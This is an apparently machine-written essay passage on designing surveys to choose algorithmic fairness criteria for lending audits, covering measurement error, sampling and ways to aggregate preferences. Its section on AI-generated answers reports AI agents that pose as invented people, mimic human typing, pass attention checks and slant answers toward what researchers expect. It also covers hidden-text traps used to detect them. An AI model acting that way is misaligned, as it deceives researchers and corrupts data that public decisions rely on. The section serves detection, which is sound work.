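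Saha and colleagues discarded questions that correlated poorly with the rest, which left four to eight for each rule. The average score was 53%. Seven of the nine original questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would not have done much worse. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school. Respondents' confidence in their understanding was unrelated to their scores, so a researcher cannot tell who has understood by asking them.

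Respondents understood equal false negative rates least, scoring 11 points lower than on statistical parity. In the hiring example, "positive" means a job offer, so a false negative is a qualified applicant who gets no offer. The equivalent in lending is a good payer who is refused a loan, which the lender's auditor counts as a false positive. Several of Saha and colleagues' respondents could not see why a qualified candidate would be turned down at all. Equal false negative rates did best in several of the studies comparing fairness definitions, but where those studies described the rule in words, some of the support may have come from people who misread it. Stating the rule positively, as "equal shares of good payers get a loan", might help, but Saha and colleagues did not test this.

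A choice experiment is easier for respondents in one way, because they compare numbers of people instead of applying an abstract rule. But they still have to keep track of which 100 people each number refers to.

Researchers often exclude people who fail a comprehension test. Hannan and colleagues excluded anyone who could not answer three questions about the tutorial, and the second study by Mourali and colleagues kept only people who passed its checks. This reduces noise but changes who is in the sample. Suppose 30% of the public have a degree, and 80% of graduates pass the test, compared with 50% of non-graduates. Graduates then make up 41% of the people who remain. The researcher can weight them down to 30%, but the non-graduates who passed then represent those who failed, whose preferences may differ. Saha and colleagues found that people who understood a rule better liked it slightly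 less (a correlation of −0.11).

A better approach is to explain the table again to people who fail the test and let them retake it. The researcher should then report the trade-off rate with and without those who still fail. If the two rates are close, the exclusions hardly matter.

### Inconsistent answers

Many people change their answer when they see the same task twice. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published choice experiments on topics such as housing developments and climate agreements. Their 3,289 US respondents did five tasks from a study and then the first task again, with the two options swapped. On average, 77% chose the same option both times, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The average for each study ranged from 73% to 81%.

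All these respondents had passed an attention check, so screening out inattentive people does not solve the problem. Memory did not inflate the figure, since none of the 9,472 respondents across all of Clayton and colleagues' surveys reported noticing a repeated task.

Inconsistency shrinks the estimated effects, and the amount follows from the share of matching answers.

1. Let τ be the probability that a respondent chooses the option they do not actually prefer.
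2. Two answers to the same task match if both are right or both are wrong, so the share that match is (1 − τ)² + τ².
3. If 77% match, τ is about 0.13.
4. If a share ρ of people prefer an option, the share who choose it is ρ(1 − τ) + (1 − ρ)τ, which equals τ + ρ(1 − 2τ).
5. The difference between two such shares, such as an AMCE, is therefore 1 − 2τ times its true size, or about 0.73 times.

The correction reverses the last two steps. To correct an AMCE, the researcher divides it by 1 − 2τ. To correct the share choosing an option, the researcher subtracts τ and then divides by 1 − 2τ. If 60% of people really prefer the lender's equal-error design, a survey with 77% consistency would show 57%, and the correction would restore the 60%. projoint's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias* describes a free software package that makes this correction using one repeated task per person.

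If respondents in the first study by Mourali and colleagues were as inconsistent as the average in Clayton and colleagues' surveys, the correction would raise estimated support for the equal-impact algorithm from 66% to about 72% among Democrats and lower it from 33% to about 27% among Republicans. It would not change the study's trade-off rate between accuracy and disparity, because it enlarges both AMCEs by the same proportion.

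Inconsistent answers can even reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose closing a gap raises support by 10 points in one group, whose answers to a repeated question match 70% of the time, and by 8 points in another, whose answers match 85% of the time. The survey will show 6.3 points for the first group and 6.7 for the second. Researchers who compare groups therefore need a separate consistency figure for each one.

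Bogiatzis-Gibbons assumed 80% consistency for the children's social care survey. If consistency were 77%, the smallest detectable effect would rise from 3.9 to 4.1 percentage points.

The correction assumes that everyone has a definite preference in every pair and that any change of answer is a mistake. Someone who is nearly indifferent has no such preference, so the correction would make the public look more decided than it is. Clayton and colleagues have some evidence that near-indifference is not the main reason answers change, because consistency did not depend systematically on how different the two options were or how complicated their descriptions were. But Jonker and colleagues got more consistent choices by simplifying the tasks. Comparing six rows of error rates may also be harder than any task in the eight studies, so a fairness survey needs its own repeated task.

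Researchers should not apply this correction to mixed-logit coefficients, because the model already includes a random error for each choice. They can use the repeated task to check the model instead. Someone who chooses an option with probability p will give matching answers with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the earlier example with three types of people, the model predicts that only 55% of answers to the lending task will match. If 77% of real answers to that task matched, the model would overstate how much chance affects people's choices.

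### Choices without consequences

Survey answers don't affect who gets a loan. In *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment to test whether people express different fairness preferences when their choices have real consequences. They proposed to pay 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk to transcribe handwriting, and then ask them to choose between ways of dividing a bonus. Half the workers would make hypothetical choices, while the other half would know that one of their votes, picked at random, would take effect. Some workers in each half would also see how each scheme would change the lowest, highest and average payments.

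Peng and colleagues chose pay because it involves the same conflict as the fairness criteria. One principle is that people in different groups who do the same work should get the same pay, which corresponds to equality of opportunity. Another is that people in different groups who get the same pay should have done the same work, which is close to predictive parity. If pay depends on an imperfect measure of work and the groups differ, the two principles cannot both hold.

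The paper sets out a plan and an analysis but reports no results, so it does not show how much hypothetical fairness preferences differ from real ones. Workers dividing a bonus also have money at stake, unlike most people who judge a lender.

Evidence on whether hypothetical choices match real behavior is mixed. In the protocol for the children's social care survey, Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that economists have consistently found that people overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical, perhaps more so for public goods. Fair lending resembles a public good, since most respondents would pay nothing for it and benefit only indirectly. But Hannan and colleagues cite a study by Hainmueller and colleagues in which a choice experiment came within two percentage points of real behavior. That study concerned decisions about immigrants, and it is unclear whether choices between tables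 of error rates would match real behavior as closely.

Exaggeration matters most when respondents weigh fairness against their own money or convenience. If they exaggerate their concern about false positives and about precision equally, the trade-off rate between the two stays the same. Some exaggeration wouldn't change the result for the invented lender's trade-off between fairness and accuracy either. At the trade-off rate from the second study by Mourali and colleagues, respondents would have to be exaggerating their concern for equality more than fivefold before the accuracy lost under the equal-error design mattered more to them than the equality gained.

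Researchers can compare survey answers about a new car or a brand of yogurt with sales. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that no such data exist for AI systems in public services, and probably never will, because most people will never buy one. In lending, people do choose between banks, but applicants rarely know how often a bank wrongly refuses people in each group, and they choose mainly for themselves. Their choice of bank would therefore not reveal which rule they want all banks to follow.

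An auditor who commissions a survey and intends to use the results to choose a fairness criterion can truthfully tell respondents so. The researcher could tell only a random half of them and compare the two groups' trade-off rates. This would show whether people answer differently when they expect their answers to have consequences, although an uncertain influence on a future audit is a much weaker incentive than a real payment.

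### Context and wording

A trade-off rate from one setting is useful in another only if the same considerations drive people's choices in both. Plausibly, people want to equalize whichever mistake does the most harm. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024) tested this idea with 213 US residents in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*. Each person considered one of three systems: one that predicted who would need intensive care, one that recognized the faces of medical staff, and one that detected fraudulent rent payments.

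Respondents first chose between a model that met predictive parity, with equal false discovery rates across racial groups, and a model that met statistical parity, flagging equal shares of each group. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome. Respondents then compared their choice with a model that had equal false omission rates. Finally, they rated the harm from each kind of mistake.

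On a scale from 0 to 2, people rated the harm to a patient at 1.9 for wrongly predicting that intensive care was unnecessary and at 1.1 for the opposite mistake. For face recognition, they considered letting in an intruder worse than locking out a staff member. Yet their choices between predictive parity and statistical parity did not differ significantly across the three settings, and their harm ratings did not significantly predict those choices.

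This evidence is weaker than it looks because the published averages and p-values fit a risk analysis of about 118 people, not 213, and some of the correlations rest on fewer than 60. One of these was −0.15, in the expected direction, but with so few people the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.40 to 0.11. The options also did not match the idea well, because someone worried about false positives would naturally want equal false positive rates, and no model offered that. A person could therefore care a great deal about harm and have no clear reason to prefer any of the three models.

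Hannan and colleagues found stronger effects of context in their survey about who should receive a benefit or service. Respondents considered a person's upbringing when allocating affordable housing but not when allocating a COVID medication. They favored old people for palliative care and young people for life-saving treatment. Asking what would be "fair" instead of who "should" get something seldom changed the answers, and did so only when the stakes were low.

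These results suggest that the choice between synonyms in the question affects answers less than what respondents learn about the setting and the systems. The gap between the predictions from the surveys by Mourali and colleagues and by Bansak and Paulson suggests much the same, since the two surveys described similar choices very differently.

A survey meant to guide lending audits should be about lending and should describe what happens to a good payer who is refused. The researcher can write two or three reasonable versions of the introduction, assign them to respondents at random and estimate a trade-off rate for each. People prefer the lender's equal-error design when the rate is above 0.85. If one version gives a rate above that threshold and another gives a rate below it, the auditor should not treat either result as the public's view.

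### Who is in the sample

Most fairness surveys recruit from panels such as Prolific, whose members sign up to take studies for money. Quotas can make the sample resemble the population in a few respects. For the children's social care survey, Prolific was to match the sample to the UK census on five age brackets, sex and five ethnic categories. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that such a sample is not comparable to a random one, because everyone on the panel has the digital skills to join it.

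Quotas fail if panel members differ from other people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Suppose 50% of the public is comfortable with technology, compared with 80% of the panel. If the equal-error design is preferred by 60% of people who are comfortable with technology and 45% of those who are not, true support is 52.5%, but the panel will show 57%. Quotas will not reduce this error if the difference in comfort is the same in every age, sex and ethnic category. A larger sample will not reduce it either. With 2,211 people, the margin of error is about two points, so the interval around 57% would exclude the true figure.

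Without quotas, a panel sample can be lopsided. Haider and colleagues balanced their Prolific sample by race but not by age or sex; 73% of respondents were women and 47% were under 25. Quotas can also go unfilled. Saha and colleagues aimed to match the US census and ran a second round of recruitment for people without degrees. Even so, 43% of their sample had a bachelor's degree, compared with 29% of the population, and 8% were Hispanic, compared with 18%.

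According to *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026), members of panels that anyone can join also take more surveys than members of panels recruited by random sampling, and people who take many surveys may differ from people who take few.

Weighting can correct a known imbalance. In the example above, the researcher could count each comfortable person as 0.625 of a person and everyone else as 2.5, which restores the true 52.5%. This makes the estimate less precise, since 2,211 weighted answers would be only as informative as about 1,400 unweighted ones. Weighting works only if the survey measures comfort with technology, reliable figures exist for the whole population, and panel members in each category answer like people in the same category outside the panel. It also cannot represent people whom the panel does not reach, such as those who never go online.

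The people an audit is meant to protect are often a small part of the sample. In the children's social care survey, a group that was an eighth of the sample would contain 276 people. The smallest detectable effect in that group would be about 8.5 percentage points, or 11 after the correction for inconsistent answers. Most of the differences between attributes in the surveys of algorithms were smaller than that. A survey of this size could detect a public preference for the equal-error design but not whether the group with more wrongly refused applicants shares it. There would probably be even fewer people who had recently been refused a loan.

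To measure the preferences of both the affected groups and the public, researchers can recruit more people from the affected groups than their share of the population, analyze them separately, and weight them back down when estimating the public's overall view. Haider and colleagues recruited 108 white people and 105 people from other groups, and the two groups' average preferences often leaned in opposite directions. But the second group combined African Americans, Latinos and Africans, who may not agree with one another. Weighting also doesn't settle the ethical question of whether affected people's views should count for more than their share of the population.

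### AI-generated answers

Quotas and weights rely on respondents being who they say they are. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person with a given age, income, education and political party. The agent remembers its earlier answers and can imitate human typing and mouse movements. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It usually declined to try tasks that few people can do, such as writing code in an old programming language. Each survey cost about five cents to complete, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

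Random clicking adds noise and usually makes effects look smaller, but Westwood's agent could make them look larger because it worked out what researchers expected to find. In an experiment on support for a military strike, it guessed in more than 84% of trials that people would be readier to attack a country that was not a democracy. Its answers then differed by 34 percentage points between the democratic and non-democratic versions of the country, compared with about 9 among people.

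In the lending survey, an agent might similarly conclude that the researcher is interested in fairness and always choose whichever program looks more equal. If a tenth of the sample did this, true support of 50% for the equal-error design would appear as 55%. Repeating a task would not reveal the problem, because agents following a fixed rule give the same answer each time, which would raise the sample's consistency from 77% to 79%. A latent class model might put the agents in their own class, which the researcher could mistake for a principled minority.

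Westwood showed what an AI agent can do but did not measure how many are taking surveys, which Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to do in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five that caught many agents but almost no people. The most effective test looked for unnatural typing. Others hid instructions in transparent text that only an AI would read, or set tasks that are easy for AI but nearly impossible for people.

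The table shows the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests. The last column shows the apparent support for the equal-error design if true support were 50%, in the worst case where every respondent who failed was an agent that favored it.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test | Apparent support, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% | – |
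| Prolific | 6.0% | 53% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 54% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 55% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 56% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 57% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 60% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 70% |

Prolific's figure did not differ significantly from that for people tested in person. Some of the failures elsewhere may also come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. Each platform had only 76 to 205 respondents, but the difference between Mechanical Turk and the rest is too large to be chance. Mechanical Turk respondents also rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people tested in person did, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test.

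A study funded by Prolific found less contamination. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The study recruited people with high approval ratings, which may partly explain the difference. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers test the tool.

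Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than surviving on a managed panel, which tracks each member's identity, device and behavior over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound, and the low failure rate on Prolific supports it. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also found that an agent built with full knowledge of their tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1. That cost deters people seeking money, but not a lender or campaign group willing to pay to influence an audit criterion. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national election polls.

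Human fraud is also a problem. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that a researcher named Litman found people trading advice on how to get into surveys and selling Mechanical Turk identities. Many apparent bots were people in other countries with little English. Fake answers have also appeared in surveys similar to choice experiments. *Unique and shared partner priorities for supporting engagement in knowledge mobilization*, a study of children's pain in which people picked the most and least important items from lists, removed 486 responses judged fraudulent. It checked for shared internet addresses, illogical answers and completion in under ten minutes. Those checks would catch careless fraud but probably not an agent like Westwood's.

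Real panel members may also ask a chatbot for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting does not prove they used AI, and choosing between two programs requires no writing. But someone confused by six rows of error rates could easily paste the table into a chatbot and ask which program is fairer. The survey would then record the chatbot's answer under a real person's age, sex and ethnicity. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues caution that their tests may miss this kind of help.

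The main results on trading accuracy for equality predate these agents, since Bansak and Paulson collected their data in 2022 and Mourali and colleagues ran their first study in 2023. The agents do threaten new surveys, including the one the lender's auditor would need. That survey should use a panel that verifies identities, and detection tests that researchers have tried on real people but not published in advance. Because choice tasks involve no typing, it should also include at least one question requiring a written answer.

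Because the choice of an audit criterion is consequential, the researcher should also give the same tasks to a smaller sample recruited at random by postal address, and interview some of its members in person. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the threat from AI is much smaller when researchers select participants in advance, and almost nonexistent in face-to-face interviews. If the trade-off rate in this sample clearly differs from the panel's, the auditor should rely on the smaller sample despite its wider margin of error.

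## From many preferences to one audit criterion

A mixed logit estimates how people's preferences are distributed, but an auditor needs one rule that passes or fails a system. Somebody has to choose a method for deriving the rule from the distribution, and reasonable methods can give opposite answers from the same estimates.

### When the average and the majority disagree

Suppose that, in the logit's units of utility, the equal-error design is worth 0.5 less than the equal-precision design to 60% of people and 1.5 more to the other 40%. The average difference is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1.5 = +0.3. Under the logit formula, people in the first group have a 37.8% chance of choosing the equal-error design and people in the second have an 81.8% chance, so its predicted share is 0.6 × 37.8% + 0.4 × 81.8%, or about 55%. The average and the predicted share both favor the equal-error design, even though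 60% of people prefer the equal-precision design.

The equal-error design has the higher average utility because a strong preference can outweigh a weaker one that more people hold. This makes sense only if a difference of 1.5 for one person really is three times as important as a difference of 0.5 for another. The survey cannot establish that, because logit utilities are measured relative to the noise in each person's answers. If the 60% answered with three times as much noise as the 40%, their −0.5 would be −1.5 on the other group's scale, and the average would be −0.3. The average turns negative whenever the 60% are more than twice as noisy as the 40%.

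Measuring everyone's preferences in points of a gap doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which gap is used. Suppose all these people put a weight of 0.05 on each point of precision gap. The utilities above then imply weights on each point of false positive gap of about 0.019 for the 60% and 0.114 for the 40%. Measured in points of precision gap, switching to the equal-error design is a loss of 10 points for each of the 60% and a gain of 30 for each of the 40%, which averages to a gain of 6. Measured in points of false positive gap, the same switch is a loss of about 27 points for each of the 60% and a gain of about 13 for each of the 40%, which averages to a loss of about 11. People's choices are the same in both calculations, so they can't be used to determine which unit is right for adding up people's interests.

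Noise also shifts the predicted share toward the equal-error design, because the 60% choose against their own preference 38% of the time and the 40% do so only 18% of the time. The table shows the predicted share at different levels of noise, with everyone's preferences held fixed.

| Noise, compared with the survey | Share choosing the equal-error design |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 53% |
| The same | 55% |
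| Half as much | 54% |
| A quarter as much | 47% |
| None | 40% |

A clearer questionnaire could therefore reverse one design's small lead over the other without changing anyone's preferences. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also thinks predicted shares are unlikely to mean much for entirely hypothetical systems.

The most common version of the mixed logit assumes that people's weights are normally distributed, so it cannot show a conflict between the average and the majority. Under this assumption, the difference in utility between any two designs is also normally distributed. Its mean and median are then equal, so the average person and the majority always prefer the same design. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread as this example would imply that 62% of people prefer the equal-error design, when only 40% do. To check for such a conflict, researchers should also fit a model that allows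 skewed distributions, such as a latent class model.

### What an AMCE says about majorities

Political scientists have argued about the same problem with the AMCE. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that researchers often read AMCEs as measures of what most people want. They show that an AMCE can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is rational.

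This can happen without any noise. Suppose the lender's programs differ in design and in whether a loan officer reviews each refusal, and people rank the four combinations as follows.

| Rank | 60% of people | 40% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal-precision, with review | Equal-error, with review |
| 2 | Equal-error, with review | Equal-error, no review |
| 3 | Equal-precision, no review | Equal-precision, with review |
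| 4 | Equal-error, no review | Equal-precision, no review |

When both programs have review or neither does, 60% of people prefer the equal-precision design and 40% prefer the equal-error design. The 60% care more about review than about design, while the 40% care more about design. Since each program may or may not include review, an equal-error program can be paired with an equal-precision program in four ways. Everyone chooses the equal-error program when only it includes review, and 40% choose it in each of the other three pairs. The equal-error design therefore averages 55% of the choices, although it loses three of the four votes. Once the survey also includes pairs of programs with the same design, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of the equal-error design is +5 percentage points.

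Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues defended the AMCE, arguing, in Bogiatzis-Gibbons's summary, that it correctly measures a feature's effect on the share of people who choose an option. In an election, candidates differ in many ways at once, so a preference that nearly everyone holds weakly will change few votes. A measure that ignored how strongly people felt would exaggerate that preference's importance.

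Both sides are right about what an AMCE measures, but they disagree about which question is worth asking. An auditor comparing two designs for one lender, with everything else equal, is asking a different question from someone predicting votes among randomly assembled programs. The auditor could not use a positive AMCE for equal error rates to report that most people want them. Bansak and Paulson's bail coefficients predicted 55% support for the equal-error design, but that would not justify the claim either, because the share is also 55% in the example where 60% of people prefer the other design.

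To find out what the majority prefers, a researcher has to estimate how many people prefer each option. Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, do this with a neural network that predicts a person's logit weights from characteristics such as age, party and education. They can then calculate, for any two options, the share of people for whom one has the higher utility, leaving out the random part of utility. In the example with 60% and 40%, perfect estimates would give a share of 40% for the equal-error design.

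Acharya and colleagues reanalyzed a survey in which 1,191 people chose between political candidates. A candidate's gender had a small, statistically insignificant average effect, yet they estimated from their model that 83% of respondents preferred women. Gender accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much people liked different candidates, compared with 66% for the candidates' policy agendas. Most respondents apparently had a slight preference for women that rarely decided their choice.

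The 83% is less certain than it sounds. As Acharya and colleagues acknowledge, the network estimates the average preference of everyone with the same recorded characteristics. It therefore misses disagreement among those people. If the 60% and the 40% in the lending example did not differ in age, party or any other recorded characteristic, the network would assign everybody the same small positive preference for the equal-error design. The estimated support would then be unanimous, even though most people oppose the design. Acharya and colleagues also note that statisticians have yet to develop formal confidence intervals for such shares.

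Another approach estimates each respondent's preferences from their own choices. *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* proposes a way to do this with no more assumptions than an ordinary AMCE requires, though it recommends changes to the choice tasks. Noise remains a serious problem when each person answers only a few questions. Suppose everyone in the lending example compared the two designs seven times and the researcher recorded the design each person chose more often. About a quarter of the 60% would be misclassified, compared with 2% of the 40%, and the equal-error design would appear to have 54% support. If people really do fall into a few camps, a latent class model does better because it estimates the size of each camp from everyone's answers together.

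### Ways to build the rule

A regulator could score each system by a weighted sum of its gaps and fail any system above a certain score:

score = r × (gap in false positive rates) + (gap in precision)

Here r is the trade-off rate, in points of precision gap per point of false positive gap. The average weights in the example give r = 1.13. The equal-precision design then scores 23.8 and the equal-error design 17.8, which is better because lower scores mean smaller weighted gaps. The 60% have a rate of 0.37, which reverses the order because the equal-precision design then scores 7.8 and the equal-error design still scores 17.8. The regulator therefore has to decide whose rate to use. It also has to set a pass mark, because the weights only rank systems. Under any pass mark, a system can make up for a large gap on one measure with a small gap on the other, which people who refuse to trade would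 reject.

Liang and colleagues connect weighted sums to the tolerances that auditors normally use. A designer who minimizes a weighted sum of the overall error rate and the gap between groups gets the same system as one who minimizes errors while keeping the gap below some limit. The limit that matches a given weight depends on what systems are achievable. For example, at the rate estimated from Mourali and colleagues' second study, people would give up 0.46 points of accuracy to close one point of a gap in wrong refusals. For the invented lender, closing each point lowers accuracy by only about 0.08 points, so that weight implies closing the gap completely. Suppose that another lender with the same gap of 21 points could close the first 10 points by giving up 0.2 points of accuracy for each, but would have to give up 0.6 for each further point. The same weight would then imply stopping at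 a gap of 11 points. A regulator who imposes one tolerance on both lenders is therefore applying different trade-off rates to them, because the same rate would lead to different gaps.

The regulator could instead find the most preferred point on the frontier of achievable systems. Liang and colleagues plot each possible system by its error rates for two groups, and show that the shape of the frontier depends on the information the system uses. If the system can use group membership, the group with more errors gets its lowest achievable error rate at every point on the frontier. Designers can then narrow the gap only by raising the other group's error rate. The lender's two designs roughly follow this pattern, since switching to the equal-error design leaves group A's error rate unchanged and raises group B's.

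If the system cannot use group membership, narrowing the gap in error rates may mean making more mistakes about both groups. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a test with two possible results is wrong for 25% of one group and 33% of the other. Replacing the test with a coin toss half the time would raise these rates to 37.5% and 41.7%, which halves the gap. The rates become equal only when a coin toss replaces the test in every case, and both are then 50%.

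Some people might still choose a more equal system that is worse for everybody. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of subjects made such choices. A survey that showed only the gap between groups would hide that both were worse off, so researchers who want to know which point on the frontier people prefer also have to show them the error rates.

Choosing from the frontier ensures that the preferred system can be built, but this approach suits a lender designing a system better than an outside auditor, who seldom knows what else the lender could have built. The framework also defines each group's error as an average over all its members. This definition includes false positive and false negative rates but excludes precision, which is an average over only the people flagged, so the frontier alone is not enough to choose between the lender's two designs.

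A majority vote between two feasible designs avoids comparing how strongly different people feel. The researcher calculates each person's utility for both designs, without the noise term, and counts how many people get higher utility from each. In the example, the equal-precision design wins by 60% to 40%. A vote ignores how much the losing side minds, and whether a majority may override the people who bear the errors is a question for political philosophy.

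Votes can also fail to produce a winner when there are more than two systems. Suppose the lender adds a third design that meets statistical parity. A third of people rank equal precision first, then equal error, then statistical parity. Another third rank equal error first, then statistical parity, then equal precision. The rest rank statistical parity first, then equal precision, then equal error. Equal precision then beats equal error, equal error beats statistical parity, and statistical parity beats equal precision, each by two to one. Whichever design the regulator chose, two thirds of people would prefer one of the others.

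This cannot happen if the systems differ along a single scale and everyone likes a system less the further it is from their favorite point. The median person's favorite then beats every alternative in a majority vote. A regulator that has already chosen equal false positive rates could therefore use such a vote to set the tolerance.

A related idea is to choose a tolerance that most people accept, even if it isn't the one they like best. Suppose a quarter of people accept a false positive gap of up to 2 points, a quarter up to 5, a quarter up to 10 and a quarter up to 20. Then 75% of people accept a tolerance of 5 points, and 50% accept a tolerance of 10. If 75% also accept a precision gap of 5 points, the share who accept both 5-point tolerances could be as low as 50%, because different people may object to each. Both of the lender's designs would fail a test that applied these two tolerances.

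To measure acceptance, the survey has to offer a "neither" option or ask whether each system is acceptable. Asking whether people object to a gap in principle is not enough. Acharya and colleagues also reanalyzed a survey about candidates who had done something undemocratic, such as ignoring the courts. According to their model, fewer than 5% of respondents approved of any of the seven actions, but majorities of liberals, moderates and conservatives would have accepted most of them from a candidate of their own party. People may similarly dislike a gap in false positive rates and still accept it if the alternative is many more bad loans. A question about how large a gap people would tolerate should therefore describe what the lender would have to do to stay within that limit.

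The last option is to report several criteria together, with the share of the public that prioritizes each. The auditor could then fail a system only if it had large gaps in both error rates and precision. Each of the lender's designs would pass, because each has no gap on one of the two criteria. This rule needs no weights and still catches systems that neither camp would defend. But it lets the lender choose between equal precision and equal error rates, and the lender will presumably choose whichever is more profitable. When the public is split 60–40, that may be better than presenting one camp's view as everyone's. The regulator should still fix the list of criteria in advance so that lenders can't add a flattering one later.

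### Latent classes as moral uncertainty

Philosophers face a similar problem when they are unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal is to score an action under each theory, multiply each score by the probability that the theory is correct, and add up the results. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, adapt this to AI systems that make decisions for a society. They replace the theories with the classes in a latent class model and the probability that a theory is correct with the share of people in a class:

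value of an option = sum over classes of (share of people in the class × the option's utility for that class)

Martinho and colleagues tested the formula on 1,584 choices by 99 Dutch car commuters, who decided whether to support transport policies that would change car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. The model had three classes of people: 14% cared only about tax, 22% cared most about travel time, and 65% wanted improvements in everything, especially safety. At least four classes would have been best by a standard measure of fit, but the researchers kept three because they were easier to interpret.

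They then generated 5,000 random pairs of policies and compared the formula's choices with those of a plain logit that gave everyone the same weights. The two disagreed in only 85 pairs, or 1.7%. Martinho and colleagues take these cases as evidence that allowing for moral uncertainty is worthwhile. The low rate of disagreement is unsurprising, since the formula averages the classes' utilities and the plain logit already estimates something close to an average.

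The average and the majority also conflict in the published utilities. Two of the policies reduce both travel time and injuries, but one lowers tax and increases deaths, while the other raises tax and reduces deaths. The formula gives the low-tax policy 3.34 and the safer policy 3.07, and the plain logit ranks them the same way. An AI system using the formula would therefore choose the low-tax policy, even though the class containing 65% of the people it decides for prefers the safer one, by 4.21 to 3.33. The other two classes outweigh this majority because they feel more strongly about the choice, especially the class that cares only about tax.

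For the lender, the formula gives +0.3 and selects the equal-error design, so it relies on comparing strength between people, as any other average does. It also treats the popularity of a moral view as the probability that the view is right. A regulator might have good reasons to give popular views more influence, but those reasons would be about democracy and would not be evidence about which view is correct.

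### Learning the weights by adaptive questions

Metric elicitation is an alternative to the choice experiment. Hiranandani and colleagues use it to recover one expert's weights from a few adaptive questions.

Suppose the most accuracy an expert would give up to close an error-rate gap by one point is between 0 and 3.2 points. The expert first chooses between two systems that someone with a limit of 1.6 points would value equally. If the expert picks the system with the smaller gap, their limit must be above 1.6, so the next question tests 2.4. Each answer halves the range, and after six answers it is 0.05 points wide.

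This efficiency depends on consistent answers, because a mistake can send the search into the wrong half of the range. If the expert answered as inconsistently as the average respondent in Clayton and colleagues' surveys, each answer would have about a 13% chance of being wrong, and all six would be right only 43% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the more common answer would raise that to 74%, but would require 18 questions. Most mistakes would come on questions where the expert was nearly indifferent, and these affect the final estimate less.

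Metric elicitation suits cases where one person or body is responsible for the criterion and wants to state its own priorities precisely. Using it with a thousand members of the public would produce a thousand sets of weights, and the regulator would still have to choose between averaging them and following the majority.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2021) combines people's judgments without first reducing fairness to weights on a few criteria. Each person sees pairs of individuals and judges whether a fair system must treat the two alike, must treat one at least as well as the other, or may treat them differently. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate system that does not violate these judgments too much.

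Suppose a system approves one applicant with probability 80% and another with probability 50%, and 60% of the people consulted think the second should do at least as well as the first. If the regulator ignores differences of up to 10 points, the 30-point gap leaves a violation of 20 points. Weighting this by the share of people who hold the view gives 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The algorithm averages these weighted violations over all pairs and keeps the average below a cap.

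This method gives a minority's judgments some influence without measuring how strongly anyone feels, but the regulator still has to choose the 10-point allowance and the cap. Jung and colleagues tried the method on the COMPAS data with judgments from 43 people. They fitted a separate system for each person, so the experiment did not test how well the method combines conflicting views. People's ideas of fairness varied a great deal, and so did the accuracy lost in satisfying them. A small fraction of the judgments caused most of the loss.

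### Sampling error and the pass mark

Every figure from the survey has a margin of error, which matters when the regulator sets the rule. Every gap that the auditor measures also has one, which matters when applying the rule.

The researcher can see how the survey's error affects a rule by drawing many sets of coefficients from their estimated distribution and applying the rule to each set. In an earlier example, the estimated trade-off rate was 0.8 with a standard error of 0.10, and the equal-error design is better at any rate above 0.85. The equal-error design would therefore be better in about a third of the draws and the equal-precision design in the rest, so the regulator should treat the choice between them as open.

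A majority rule needs care because its result switches abruptly at 50%. The researcher can resample whole respondents, refit the model each time and see how often the preferred criterion changes. Suppose the model estimates that 60% of people prefer equal precision, with a standard error of 6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 72%, so even a 20-point lead doesn't establish a majority. Comparing several plausible models also matters because resampling with one model cannot reveal that its distribution has the wrong shape.

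A regulator that wants a tolerance most people accept can allow for sampling error by requiring more than a bare majority in the survey. If 51% of a random sample of 2,000 people say a gap of 10 points is acceptable, the share of the population that agrees could easily be below half. About 52% would have to say yes for the regulator to be 95% confident that more than half the population accepts the gap. If fewer do, the regulator should choose a stricter tolerance.

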